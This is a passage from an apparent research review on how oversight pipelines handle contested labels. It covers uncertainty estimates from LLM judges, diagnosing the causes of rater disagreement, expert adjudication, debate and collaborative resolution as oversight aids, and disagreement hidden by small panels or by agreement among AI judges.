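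Among the mistakes of classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's cheaper labels, 11 to 30 percent had a confidence above 0.9, compared with 2 to 14 percent for classifiers trained on human labels. If a developer saves money by training on machine labels and then sends low-confidence items to people, a larger share of the errors will go unreviewed.

Ranking by epistemic uncertainty can fail too, because the model's estimate of that uncertainty can be wrong. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, a 2026 paper on labeling emotions, tested a model whose aleatoric estimates correlated moderately with human disagreement across 23 emotion categories (0.34 to 0.42 on test data). The model's learning collapsed when its training items were selected by BALD, which ranks items by epistemic uncertainty, but remained stable with entropy or random selection. A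 model can therefore predict rater disagreement fairly well without reliably identifying where its predictions are weak.

Recent work on AI training has focused on what the model hasn't learned for lack of data. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) selects data for reward models with a network that represents a range of plausible reward functions, and differences among those functions indicate where the model lacks data. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) also learns rewards from selected comparisons, but it assumes a single annotator and mostly uses simulated preferences that are always consistent. It suggests that crowdsourced preferences may form several clusters that its methods have difficulty capturing, and it leaves multiple annotators to future work.

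### Labels for measuring a split

Lail tested separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty on an LLM judge, so this is the most direct evidence for an oversight pipeline. The goal was to estimate each item's label distribution as accurately as possible with a limited number of expert labels.

Lail's method treats the judge's forecast as a number of imaginary votes and adds the real votes to them. Suppose the judge predicts that 60 percent of raters will call the pest-control reply a refusal, and the method trusts that forecast as much as five votes. The reply then starts with three imaginary votes for "refusal" and two against. If four people rate it and only one says "refusal," the tally becomes four to five, and the estimate falls from 60 to 44 percent. In general, the tally is

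α = λq + c

where q is the judge's predicted distribution, λ is the trust in it, and c is the count of real votes for each answer. These totals define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a set of shares. The larger the totals, the narrower the range of plausible splits. Both parts of the uncertainty follow from the tally by formula, with no further calls to the judge.

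The trust placed in the judge's forecast can differ from item to item. A regression trained on ordinary labels estimates it from features such as the judge's stated confidence, how much the forecast changes when the prompt is reworded, and how closely the item resembles others that people have labeled. If raters' votes usually fall close to the judge's forecasts on a certain kind of item, the regression assigns more trust to those forecasts.

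The first test used 500 simulated three-sided dice, so that Lail knew every true distribution. Each face stood for a label, and each roll stood for one rater's vote. The judge, gpt-5.6-terra, read a description of each die and predicted the results of 100 rolls. Some descriptions gave no information about the die's bias, while others gave strong hints. The method then received between zero and ten actual rolls.

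The two estimates measured different things, as they should. The epistemic estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and 0.08 with the true spread of the die's results. The aleatoric estimate had correlations of −0.12 with the error and 0.45 with the spread.

The judge's stated confidence was almost the reverse of what a router would need. It averaged 91 out of 100 for dice the judge had no information about, and 15 for dice with the strongest hints, where its predictions were nearly perfect. Giving extra rolls to the low-confidence dice worked no better than giving them to dice chosen at random.

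The dice results could not show whether separating the two kinds of uncertainty leads to better choices. When the judge had no information about a die, it predicted equal chances for all three faces, so the items with the highest entropy were mostly the ones it had no information about. Total entropy correlated with the error at 0.57, not far below the 0.66 for the epistemic estimate.

Lail therefore turned to the 3,113 items in ChaosNLI, where people do disagree. Lail hid half of each item's 100 votes for scoring and gave the method between zero and ten of the others. Each selection rule chose 311 items, a tenth of the total, to get more labels. The table shows how much closer the extra labels brought the estimates to the hidden votes, summed over the chosen items.

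| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest epistemic uncertainty | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Largest expected gain from one more label | 12.7 |
| Widest range of plausible splits | 12.1 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy in the judge's forecast | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |
| Highest entropy after adding the votes so far | 6.9 |

The entropy of the judge's forecast measures predicted disagreement, and it was no better than chance for deciding where to buy labels. Adding the votes so far made it look even worse, presumably because items that already had several votes and had split now ranked near the top. The judge's stated confidence was useless here too. It averaged 90 out of 100 although the forecasts were poor, and its correlation with the error was only −0.13.

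The epistemic ranking's advantage is less certain than the gap between 15.0 and 8.2 suggests. Lail had planned to test a different rule, based on the expected gain from one label. That rule's advantage over entropy was inconclusive, at 4.5 units with a 95 percent interval from −2.2 to 9.4. The comparison that gave 15.0 was one of several exploratory ones, although the interval for the gap (1.7 to 11.9) excludes zero. The improvement was also small, at about 0.05 per item (15.0 units over 311 items), compared with the judge's average error of 0.46.

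Adding labels to the items with the fewest labels worked as well as using the epistemic ranking, and it requires no model. This is because the regression gave every forecast nearly the same weight, equal to about five votes, so the items differed mainly in how many real votes they had. The dice results support the more ambitious claim that the method identifies which forecasts are reliable, but there is no such support from human raters. Testing it would require a dataset with many ratings per item, where the judge's forecasts are much more accurate for some kinds of items than for others. Lail found no public dataset like that.

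Lail's formula for the expected gain from one more label shows when predicted disagreement should and shouldn't guide the choice:

gain = (1 − Σm²) / (λ + n + 1)²

The numerator is the predicted chance that two raters would differ, and n is the number of votes so far. If no item has any votes yet and the judge deserves equal trust on all of them, the denominator is the same for every item, so ranking by gain is the same as ranking by predicted disagreement. But with a trust of five, the gain from another vote on an item that already has ten is only a seventh of the gain from a first vote on an item with the same predicted split. A forecast made before any ratings arrive is therefore a reasonable guide to where the first few should go if it is accurate, which the judge's forecasts on ChaosNLI were not. If the router keeps using the initial forecast after votes come in, it will choose poorly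 where to send later ones.

Contested items also need more votes to measure precisely. Measuring an even split to a given precision takes about five times as many votes as measuring a 95–5 split, because the variance is 0.25 instead of 0.0475. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined how to divide a budget between items and raters when comparing AI systems. It found that collecting more ratings per item was an efficient way to reach statistically significant results with measures that account for the whole distribution of ratings. That finding supports larger panels in general, but the paper didn't test reserving them for contested items.

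A developer who concentrates votes has to correct for it when estimating a rate over the whole set. In the example of 1,000 reviews, even a moderately accurate router would send people a set with more than twice the full set's share of contested items. The usual correction weights each vote in inverse proportion to its chance of being collected. This can't work if items below the threshold are never reviewed, because they have no votes to weight.

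Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, used such weights and gave every possible rating some chance of selection. They wanted to estimate how different age groups would rate the politeness of emails and the offensiveness of online comments. They combined language model ratings with a small number of human ratings, and collected more of the human ratings from groups whose ratings they predicted the model would get wrong.

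With GPT-5.2, the hardest group was people aged 50 and over. On politeness, the system collected an average of 12.2 ratings from this group, compared with 9.2 under random sampling, and the error in the group's estimated average fell from 13.6 to 11.2 percentage points. But the average error across all age groups rose from 6.4 to 7.1 points. On offensiveness, the older group's error fell only from 5.6 to 5.2 points, while the average across all groups rose from 3.9 to 6.0. Collecting more ratings from the hardest group improved its estimates but worsened those for the other groups, so it is worthwhile only if the developer cares about that group in particular.

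### When a known split still needs a decision

If the goal is a majority verdict, contested items need many more votes than others. Three votes identify the majority 97 percent of the time when raters split 90–10, but only 65 percent of the time when they split 60–40. At 60–40, five votes raise the rate to 68 percent, and reaching 97 percent takes nearly 90 votes. Going from three raters to five helps more on the contested item than on the clearer one, but the verdict on the contested item still misses the majority about a third of the time.

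In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) wanted only the majority label, so they predicted which raters' responses would differ from it and canceled those requests before the raters did the work. On two image datasets, this removed more than 35 percent of repeat labels and preserved over 99.9 percent of the majority labels. However, the method drops dissenting votes, which a developer needs in order to find out how many people object.

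These results raise a serious objection to routing by predicted disagreement. If the forecast is right, the developer already knows that raters will split. More labels will confirm the split at considerable cost and delay review of items the model has no information about. Lail therefore recommends sending experts the items on which the judge lacks information, not the ones on which experts genuinely disagree.

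For labels meant to train a model or improve an estimate, the objection is largely correct once an item has a few votes. It is weaker before then, because a weak forecaster's prediction of a 60–40 split may be wrong. Prompted models did poorly on highly contested items in tests by Ni and colleagues, so a handful of votes can still change the estimate. A developer could buy five or ten votes on each item with a high forecast and stop when further votes no longer change the estimate much.

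The objection also depends on the assumption that human review is meant to reduce uncertainty. An item that is known to split raters may still need someone to decide what the pipeline should do with it, and collecting more votes doesn't reduce the loss from a wrong decision. *JUCAL* (2026) offers a related rule for model builders. They should collect more labeled examples when epistemic uncertainty dominates, but when aleatoric uncertainty dominates, they may gain more by collecting further information about each item, such as the patient's age for a health question.

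Ten more votes on the pest-control reply would reduce the standard error of its estimated share from about 15 percentage points to 11. The developer would still have to decide whether a partial answer counts as a refusal.

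## Should a contested case go to more raters, experts, a debate or a policy decision?

The right kind of review depends on why raters disagree, and a forecast of how much they will split doesn't by itself reveal why. More ratings alone would settle few contested cases. Each cause of disagreement has its own remedy:

| Cause of the split | Typical sign | Suitable review |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | Raters say they are guessing, or make different assumptions | Repair the item and collect fresh ratings |
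| Rater error or lack of knowledge | Raters make factual claims that conflict | Ask an expert, or give raters evidence to check |
| Unclear instructions | Raters agree on what the reply does but not on which label fits | Rewrite the rule |
| Conflicting values | Raters agree on the facts and the rule but weigh harms differently | Consult a broader panel, or ask whoever is accountable for the policy to decide |

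A pipeline that sends every contested case to the same queue will often apply the wrong remedy. For example, it might send a case with a missing message to an expert, who can't supply the message, or ask for a clearer rule when a rater has misread a dose.

### Finding the cause

The HealthBench physicians were more likely to disagree when context was missing, and a language model may be able to flag missing context in advance. There is much less evidence that value conflicts can be identified from a model's justifications, as Wawer and Chudziak's four-state scheme tries to do. For most cases, a few people have to look at the item before deciding where to send it.

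*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) separates two reasons raters' scores differ by having each rater mark a range of acceptable scores instead of a single score. Wide ranges mean that individual raters are unsure, which the paper calls ambiguity. Narrow ranges in different places mean that raters are sure of their answers but disagree with one another. Suppose two raters use a scale from 0 to 1. If they mark 0.2–0.8 and 0.3–0.9, their ranges have an average width of 0.6 and mostly overlap. If they mark 0.1–0.2 and 0.8–0.9, the average width is 0.1 and the ranges don't overlap. The disagreement score corrects for width because wide ranges overlap more by chance. It is −0.23 for the wide ranges and 0.10 for the narrow ones.

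Raters in the experiment scored 50 pairs of words for similarity and 50 online comments for toxicity. To reduce ambiguity, Chen and Zhang added context: an example sentence for each word, or the comment the writer was replying to. To reduce disagreement, they had small groups discuss items and write new guidelines, such as treating statements about policies rather than people as not toxic. New raters then scored the items with either the added context or the new guidelines. On the most ambiguous tenth of items, context reduced ambiguity by 21.4 percent for word pairs and 25.7 percent for comments. On the tenth with the most disagreement, the new guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2 percent for word pairs and 11.2 percent for comments.

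Each tenth contained only five items, and extreme scores tend to move towards the average on a second rating even if nothing has changed. But the mismatched remedy produced no significant reduction on the same items, so matching the remedy to the cause probably explains part of the improvement. When all the items received context, average ambiguity fell but average disagreement rose by 2 to 4 percent, an increase that could be due to chance. Chen and Zhang also simulated a router that chose a remedy for each of the most uncertain items and left the rest alone. Average ambiguity and disagreement fell, but the reductions were not statistically significant.

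A pipeline can also have someone work out why each item is disputed. *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, reports that 57 of its 1,500 items passed one check and failed another. A senior researcher judged 21 faulty and removed them. The other 36 were valid but ambiguous between categories, so they stayed in the benchmark with a flag. A larger vote would not have separated the faulty items from the ambiguous ones.

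The reasons for a disagreement are hard to reconstruct later if nobody writes them down. For *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two annotators labeled 1,000 Arabic posts related to anxiety and disagreed on 489. Two of the paper's authors then reviewed the posts and agreed on a final label for each. In 80 of the disputes (16.4 percent), the final label matched neither annotator's, so a tiebreaking vote between the two original labels could not have produced it. The reviewers recorded no reasons, so nobody can tell how many disputes came from misread posts and how many from unclear categories.

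Unclear instructions are best fixed before most of the ratings come in, because a new rule makes earlier ratings obsolete. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), the team used about 50 pilot items to find missing rules and revised the guidelines. Five annotators then labeled each item, and the team kept whatever disagreement remained. All five chose different labels on only about 1 percent of items, which the paper treats as evidence that unclear guidelines were not the main cause of disagreement. This evidence is weak because an unclear rule is more likely to split raters into two groups, as with partial refusals, than to produce five different answers.

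### One refusal, two diagnoses

Suppose the developer has decided that the pest-control reply counts as a refusal and now asks raters whether the model was right to withhold specific advice. The forecaster predicts that 60 percent will say yes, and six of the ten raters do.

The raters might have disagreed because they lacked context. If they saw only the user's last message, some may have pictured a homeowner with mice and others someone who wants to poison a neighbor's cat. The developer restores the earlier messages, in which the user complains about the cat, and shows the whole conversation to ten new raters. Nine of them say the model was right. If opinion were still split 60–40, at least nine of ten raters would side with the model only about 5 percent of the time, so the context has probably resolved most of the disagreement. The case doesn't need an expert or a policy change. The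 developer should discard the original votes, because those raters judged an incomplete item.

Suppose the raters have seen the whole conversation, in which a homeowner asks which poison works best on rats. They all understand the request. Six think the danger to children and pets justifies withholding the advice, and four think adults are entitled to information printed on the packet. Ten more raters would probably split about the same way. A toxicologist could estimate the danger but has no special authority on how much danger is acceptable.

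A broader panel, which might include parents, pet owners and pest controllers, could show how opinion varies among the people affected. But the panel's vote is only advice, and a model can't follow both sides. Whoever is accountable for the refusal policy has to decide, give a reason, and apply the decision to similar requests. Chen and Zhang's experiment didn't test this step, since crowd workers wrote the new guidelines and nobody responsible for a real policy had to approve them.

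The forecast is the same in both versions, so the first reviewer should check for missing context before sending the reply further. This check usually takes little effort. Chen and Zhang's simulated router also dealt with ambiguity first, because earlier work had found that discussion can fail when context is missing.

### Does discussion resolve splits?

Discussion can resolve many, but not all, disagreements among experts. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, divided 36 sleep technologists into 12 panels of three. Each panel classified 30-second windows of one patient's overnight recording as wakefulness, rapid eye movement (REM) sleep or one of three stages of non-REM sleep. The experts first worked alone, and at least one panel member disagreed with the others on 4,543 of the 10,349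 windows (44 percent).

The panel members then took turns reviewing the disputed windows. They could see one another's votes and arguments but not names, because pilot sessions had shown that dominant or seemingly more expert members swayed the others. For each window, the reviewer chose a stage again, cited at least one of 36 rules from the guidelines, and recorded how far the evidence met that rule. After all three had taken a turn, they agreed on 2,876 of the disputed windows (63 percent) and still disagreed on 1,667. Full agreement rose from 56 to 84 percent of all windows.

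However, the study could not show whether agreement made the answers more accurate, because it had no independent record of the true sleep stages. It also had no comparison group that reconsidered without seeing any arguments, so some experts may have changed their answers simply because colleagues had outvoted them. The changes could matter to patients because the review significantly reduced the measured share of REM sleep, which doctors use in diagnosis.

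The best predictor of a lasting dispute was disagreement over whether a specific feature, such as slow brain waves, was present. This link comes partly from the method, because experts who chose different stages usually had to cite different rules, which mention different features. The odds that a dispute would remain unresolved were also about 2.3 times as high when only some panel members had turned on a frequency filter in their display. Showing all the experts the same view might settle some of these cases.

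In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) asked crowd workers whether product reviews were sarcastic, or whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place. Groups of up to three, always including someone who disagreed, discussed each disputed case by text. Each member then privately chose a label or called the case irresolvable. Discussion made workers more accurate on the sentences, which had known answers. Workers who reconsidered alone or only saw how others had voted did not improve, although these comparison groups had only about 25 people each.

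The workers also chose reasons for each disagreement from a list. Groups were less likely to agree when more of their members blamed personal taste, an unclear definition or contradictory evidence. The odds of agreement were about one-ninth as high when everyone blamed taste as when nobody did. When a group did agree, its answer was more likely to be right if members had blamed missing context and less likely if they thought the case needed more expertise. Cases that need expertise should go to an expert, because a group without the necessary knowledge can discuss a case and agree on a wrong answer.

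Raters' first explanations may be unreliable, though. On the sentences, 49 percent of workers expected missing context to cause disagreement, but only 24 percent blamed it after discussion. A pipeline that collects raters' reasons should therefore collect them again after raters have heard the opposing arguments.

Experts' time is scarce, but their discussions can help other raters later. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020) reports a test with ten eye-care professionals who were not specialists. All ten learned which difficult cases they had labeled wrongly, and those who also read the experts' discussions better understood the reasons for the correct diagnoses. Evidence can also help raters directly, as it did in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues.

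### When debate helps a judge

Debate is a method for helping someone judge a question they can't easily answer alone. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 for overseeing AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two models argue for opposing answers and try to expose errors in each other's arguments. A person or a weaker model then decides which side is right. The method relies on the idea that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. In a routing pipeline, the debaters could argue for the two labels that divide raters.

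Most of the evidence comes from questions with known answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), reading a debate raised people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong. Among people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19, consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4 to 55.9 percent.

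A more recent experiment gives weaker support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate, while consultancy left it near 50 percent. But the debate group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so switching answers at random would also have raised its accuracy. With about 90 people in the group, 57.6 percent is not clearly better than guessing.

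Some participants discussed the debate with others after reading it, but this did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after. Combining separate votes worked at least as well, with 62.5 percent of the group verdicts correct, or 65.3 percent when more confident people's votes counted for more.

In a study by Carro and colleagues, requiring panels of language models to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. The researchers gave three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 conflicting beliefs about a topic, showed them a debate, and had them discuss it. Copies in the minority changed their answers 53.8 percent of the time, compared with 5.1 percent for copies in the majority. A pipeline should therefore collect independent votes before any discussion and let reviewers continue to disagree.

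*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when debate helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. One model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Compared with consultancy, which has no critic, debate raised the judge's F1 score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and had no measurable effect in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before using debate.

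Rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single critique provided most of the benefit. So for a factual dispute, the version of debate that takes the least work is to attach one critique to the flagged output and have the reviewer check it. The gain came mostly from catching bad answers. In the three successful pairings, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. This matters in training because approving a wrong solution rewards the error.

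### Two models that try to agree

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replaced competitive debate with a joint search for the answer. Two models begin with different answers. In each round, they read each other's arguments, identify the crux (the claim or step their disagreement depends on), and either keep their answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds. A weaker judge then reads the exchange and gives a verdict.

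The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions from the benchmarks GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The models were paired, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. On every question, exactly one model in the pair had started with the right answer. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker models.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
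| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate explanations, no exchange | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger model in each pair, alone | 64.6% |

Collaboration beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judge and benchmark. Its average advantage was 21.3 points for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but 4.3 for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. However, accepting the stronger model's original answer would have been slightly more accurate overall, provided the developer knew which model was stronger.

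The judge contributed very little. The models agreed on at least 96 percent of the questions in each benchmark, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. On more than a third of all questions, the two models agreed on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. A pipeline that treated cases as resolved when the models agreed would remove these questions from human review, even though one model had originally been right. With stronger judges, debate was about 3 to 4 points better than collaboration, so collaboration mainly suits judges who can't follow the arguments.

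### Facts and values need different treatment

These experiments could measure progress because each question had a right answer. A debater can expose a false claim about the toxicity of rat poison, and the judge can check a source. But if everyone accepts the same estimate of the danger and disagrees only about whether adults should have the information, there may be no error left to expose, and the verdict could depend on which side argues better.

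Persuasion can distort factual verdicts too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) identifies jargon, wordiness, unnoticed fallacies and anchoring (giving too much weight to the first information received) as possible distortions. Checking a source later can reveal a factual mistake, but no such check exists for a question of values. Jiang and colleagues also cite evidence that models argue more effectively for positions they already favor, so debates about values could push an oversight pipeline towards the debaters' leanings.

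Debate is still useful in these disputes because moral disagreements often contain factual ones. Some raters who oppose giving the rat-poison advice may believe that a small amount would kill a child. Debaters or collaborating models could find that the disagreement depends partly on that belief, and an expert could check it. If raters remain split after any factual error is corrected, the pipeline should send the case to the policy owner instead of picking a winner. Even if two models agreed on the remaining moral question, that would not show what the people affected think.

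### A single verdict or a recorded split

After the review, a pipeline can record one verdict or keep the distribution of votes. The main argument for a single verdict is consistency. A chatbot has to answer the rat-poison request or decline it, and two people who send the same request should get the same treatment. If a moderation system removed a random 60 percent of such posts after a 60–40 split, users could fairly call that arbitrary. A written decision also gives them something to appeal and makes clear who is responsible.

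People who favor keeping the full distribution of ratings argue that a single verdict hides the minority view. A developer who stores only "correct refusal" can't later find the rulings that 40 percent of raters opposed, or adapt the model for a community where most people would share those raters' view. Forcing agreement can also create a false record. One of the sleep technologists said "truly subjective cases" should be acknowledged as such.

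*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) tries to reconcile these positions by placing tasks on a spectrum of subjectivity. It treats disagreement from mistakes or poor instructions as noise whose cause teams should fix, and disagreement from raters' beliefs and experiences as signal they should preserve. The rule is sensible, but a single task can contain both kinds of disagreement. A set of refusals may include some replies that raters misread and others that expose a moral conflict, so the developer has to decide case by case.

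For most purposes, the pipeline can store both the raters' votes and the policy ruling. The record for the rat-poison request could contain the six-to-four vote, the diagnosis that the raters' values conflicted, the policy owner's ruling, and the reason for it. The chatbot would follow the ruling, and the votes would remain available for training forecasters and reconsidering the policy.

When the same record trains a reward model, the training target can be either the ruling or the 60–40 split. The ruling produces more consistent behavior but omits the objections to the refusal, while the split preserves them but gives the model a weaker signal about what to do. The ruling is probably the better target where an accountable person has made one, and the split is better elsewhere. Votes that raters cast without seeing the full conversation shouldn't be used for either target, because they reflect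 a defect in the item.

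## When does a forecast of agreement hide real disagreement?

None of these kinds of review helps when the router passes a contested case as settled. Reviewers soon notice when a forecaster wrongly flags an item that everyone agrees on, and the mistake wastes a few ratings. But if it wrongly passes a contested item, the automatic verdict stands, other models may train on it, and nobody learns that people would have objected. Hidden disagreement is a real split among raters that the forecast or the collected labels show as agreement. In the earlier example with 1,000 reviews, a forecaster with an AUROC of 0.72 left about 1,930 contested cases among the 9,000 items that no person saw. A better model would reduce that number, but some hidden disagreement comes from the labels and the choice of raters.

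### Forecasts shrink towards the middle

In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Leixin Zhang and Çağrı Çöltekin trained small networks to forecast disagreement from text. They used three datasets:

- about 35,800 items rated for offensiveness on a three-point scale, with an average of four ratings each;
- 5,990 items rated for hate speech on a three-point scale, with about 11 ratings each;
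- about 106,000 comments rated for toxicity on a five-point scale, mostly with five ratings each.

The rank correlation between predicted and actual variance ranged from about 0.3 for toxicity to 0.45 for hate speech. Predicted variance rose with actual variance, but too slowly. It was rarely zero when raters agreed completely, and it barely distinguished moderate disagreement from severe disagreement.

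Zhang and Çöltekin also wanted to find items that split raters into opposing camps, so they defined an opposition index:

opposition index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

Here P_low, P_mid and P_high are the shares of raters who chose the bottom, middle and top of the scale. One post in the offensiveness data joked that Donald Trump would love April Fools' Day, the one day when fake news is acceptable. Its six ratings were 0, 0, 0, 2, 2 and 2, where 0 means not offensive and 2 means offensive. Half the raters chose each end and none chose the middle, so the index is 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1, the maximum. If five raters had instead given 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2, the average rating would still be 1, but the index would be 2 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.16.

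For items with an actual index near 1, the models typically predicted about 0.4. A developer who sent reviewers only items with a forecast above 0.5 would therefore miss many of the most polarized ones. These low forecasts matter less for a router with a fixed review budget, because it only ranks items. But the models were poor at distinguishing moderate from extreme opposition, which makes the ranking less reliable at the top, where a small budget would be spent.

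Zhang and Çöltekin suggest several reasons for the low forecasts. Extreme cases are rare in the training data, and some opposition comes from raters' politics or experience, which the text doesn't reveal. A few erratic ratings can also inflate the index. Chance can inflate it too, so part of the shortfall isn't forecasting error. If 75 percent of people find a post inoffensive and the rest find it offensive, four raters will split two to two 21 percent of the time. The observed index would then be 1, but the index for the whole population is 0.5, so a forecast of 0.5 would be correct.

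Estimates of disagreement made after the labels arrive can also shrink toward the middle. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a method that uses raters' labels to separate real disagreement between groups from careless answers. In simulations, the method underestimated very high rates of disagreement and overestimated very low ones.

### Unanimous by luck

A few raters can easily agree on an item that divides the population. If people split 70–30, the chance that two random raters agree is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The table gives the chance of a unanimous panel for other splits and panel sizes.

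| True split | 2 raters | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 52% | 28% | 9% | 1% |
| 70–30 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 3% |
| 80–20 | 68% | 52% | 33% | 11% |
| 90–10 | 82% | 73% | 59% | 35% |

Suppose a quarter of 10,000 items split people 70–30 and everyone agrees on the rest. With three raters per item, about 925 of the 2,500 contested items would get unanimous ratings, making up 11 percent of all unanimously rated items. Five raters per item would reduce that share to about 5 percent.

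Developers then use these labels to train and test the next forecaster. Luck in the labels does limited damage to training because it is unrelated to the text, so with enough examples a model can still learn that raters often split on a certain kind of item. Luck also affects the test labels, as it did with HealthBench's pairs of physicians, so a test can count a correct warning as a false alarm. The developer may then adjust the model to stop giving such warnings.

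Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, examined how many raters it takes to measure polarization, meaning ratings that form separate peaks. They repeatedly drew panels of different sizes from existing datasets and checked how much the estimates varied. The estimates became steadier as panels grew to about 20 raters and improved little after that, but many datasets have only three to five ratings per item. The figure of 20 rests mainly on DICES, the chatbot safety dataset described earlier, because few others have enough ratings for the test.

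A dataset also loses disagreement that its raters expressed when a developer keeps only the majority label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found disagreement on 48.7 percent of the 15,383 training posts in HateXplain, a hate speech dataset. Raters also disagreed on 950 posts in the test set, and on 42.6 percent of these they disagreed only about whether the post was hate speech or merely offensive.

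### AI judges share blind spots

A developer with few human ratings might rely on agreement among several LLM judges, which can hide disagreement among people. Wawer and Chudziak tested a five-prompt panel that gave matching verdicts and similar justifications on some items that sharply divided people. In Kohli's test of a nine-model panel, 9.1 percent of unanimous verdicts differed from the human majority, compared with the roughly 0.02 percent expected if the models' errors had been independent.

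The models' disagreement tracked people's only weakly, which matters more for routing. The rank correlation between the entropy of the nine models' verdicts and the entropy of 100 human labels was 0.30. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, and in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike, reducing the panel's value from 2.2 independent votes to 1.9.

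Agreement between LLM judges would still be useful if they agreed for the same reasons people do. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,182 chatbot answers about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five LLM judges scored each answer on three criteria. The table shows the average correlation between the scores of two people, two judges, or a judge and a person.

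| Criterion | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

Task quality measured whether the answer met requirements that a rater could check. On this criterion, judges agreed with people 88 percent as well as people agreed with one another. The figure was 66 percent for hallucinations and 58 percent for linguistic acceptability, even though the judges agreed with one another about as well as people did. A developer who saw only the judges' scores could not tell that agreement among the judges was weaker evidence of agreement with people on these two criteria.

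Averaging the judges' scores helped up to a point. On linguistic acceptability, one judge's scores correlated at about 0.25 with the average of two people's scores, and the average of five judges' scores correlated at about 0.38. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would reach only about 0.40, compared with about 0.43 for a third person. On hallucinations, the estimated limit was only just below the human figure, so using many judges would leave only a small gap.

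The difference between judge-judge and judge-human correlation also varied by language. The judge-judge correlation was 0.23 higher in Bengali, but the two were almost equal in Telugu. Checking judges against people in one language is therefore weak evidence of whether the judges' agreement is meaningful in another.

### Pooled labels can flatter a judge

Developers often test a judge against one pooled label per item, such as the median of several people's scores. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make a judge look better than a person, especially on disputed items. A developer who trusted such a test might stop sending those items to people.

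Part of the problem is that a median is easier to match than one person's score, because it smooths out individual quirks. In one of the datasets, nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. He et al. measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.28 between Mistral Large and the students' median, and 0.23 among the students themselves, so the model seemed slightly better than a person. But when the team compared each student with the median of the other eight, alpha was 0.40. This removes the model's apparent lead, although the difference between 0.28 and 0.40 is not statistically significant with so few pieces of code.

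Looking only at contested items adds another bias. Researchers choose these items because the human raters disagreed, regardless of the judge's scores, so agreement among those raters is guaranteed to be low. On code summaries where all three raters gave different content scores, agreement among the raters was close to zero, while GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with their median was 0.41 to 0.45.

The team tested a human rater in place of the judge to see how much of this lead came from the selection. They held out one rater and used disagreement between the other two to decide which summaries were contested. The held-out rater then appeared to beat the other raters by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on summaries of Python. GPT-4 Turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30. Because a human rater gets an even larger lead from this procedure, GPT-4 Turbo's lead is not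 evidence that a judge can replace people on contested items.

A single agreement score for a whole dataset can also hide how many items raters disagree on. Six people rated, on a scale from 0 to 4, how well 400 commit messages (programmers' notes on changes to code) described the changes. Their overall agreement was 0.57, but all six gave the same score on only 8.5 percent of the messages, and their scores differed by at least two points on 45 percent.

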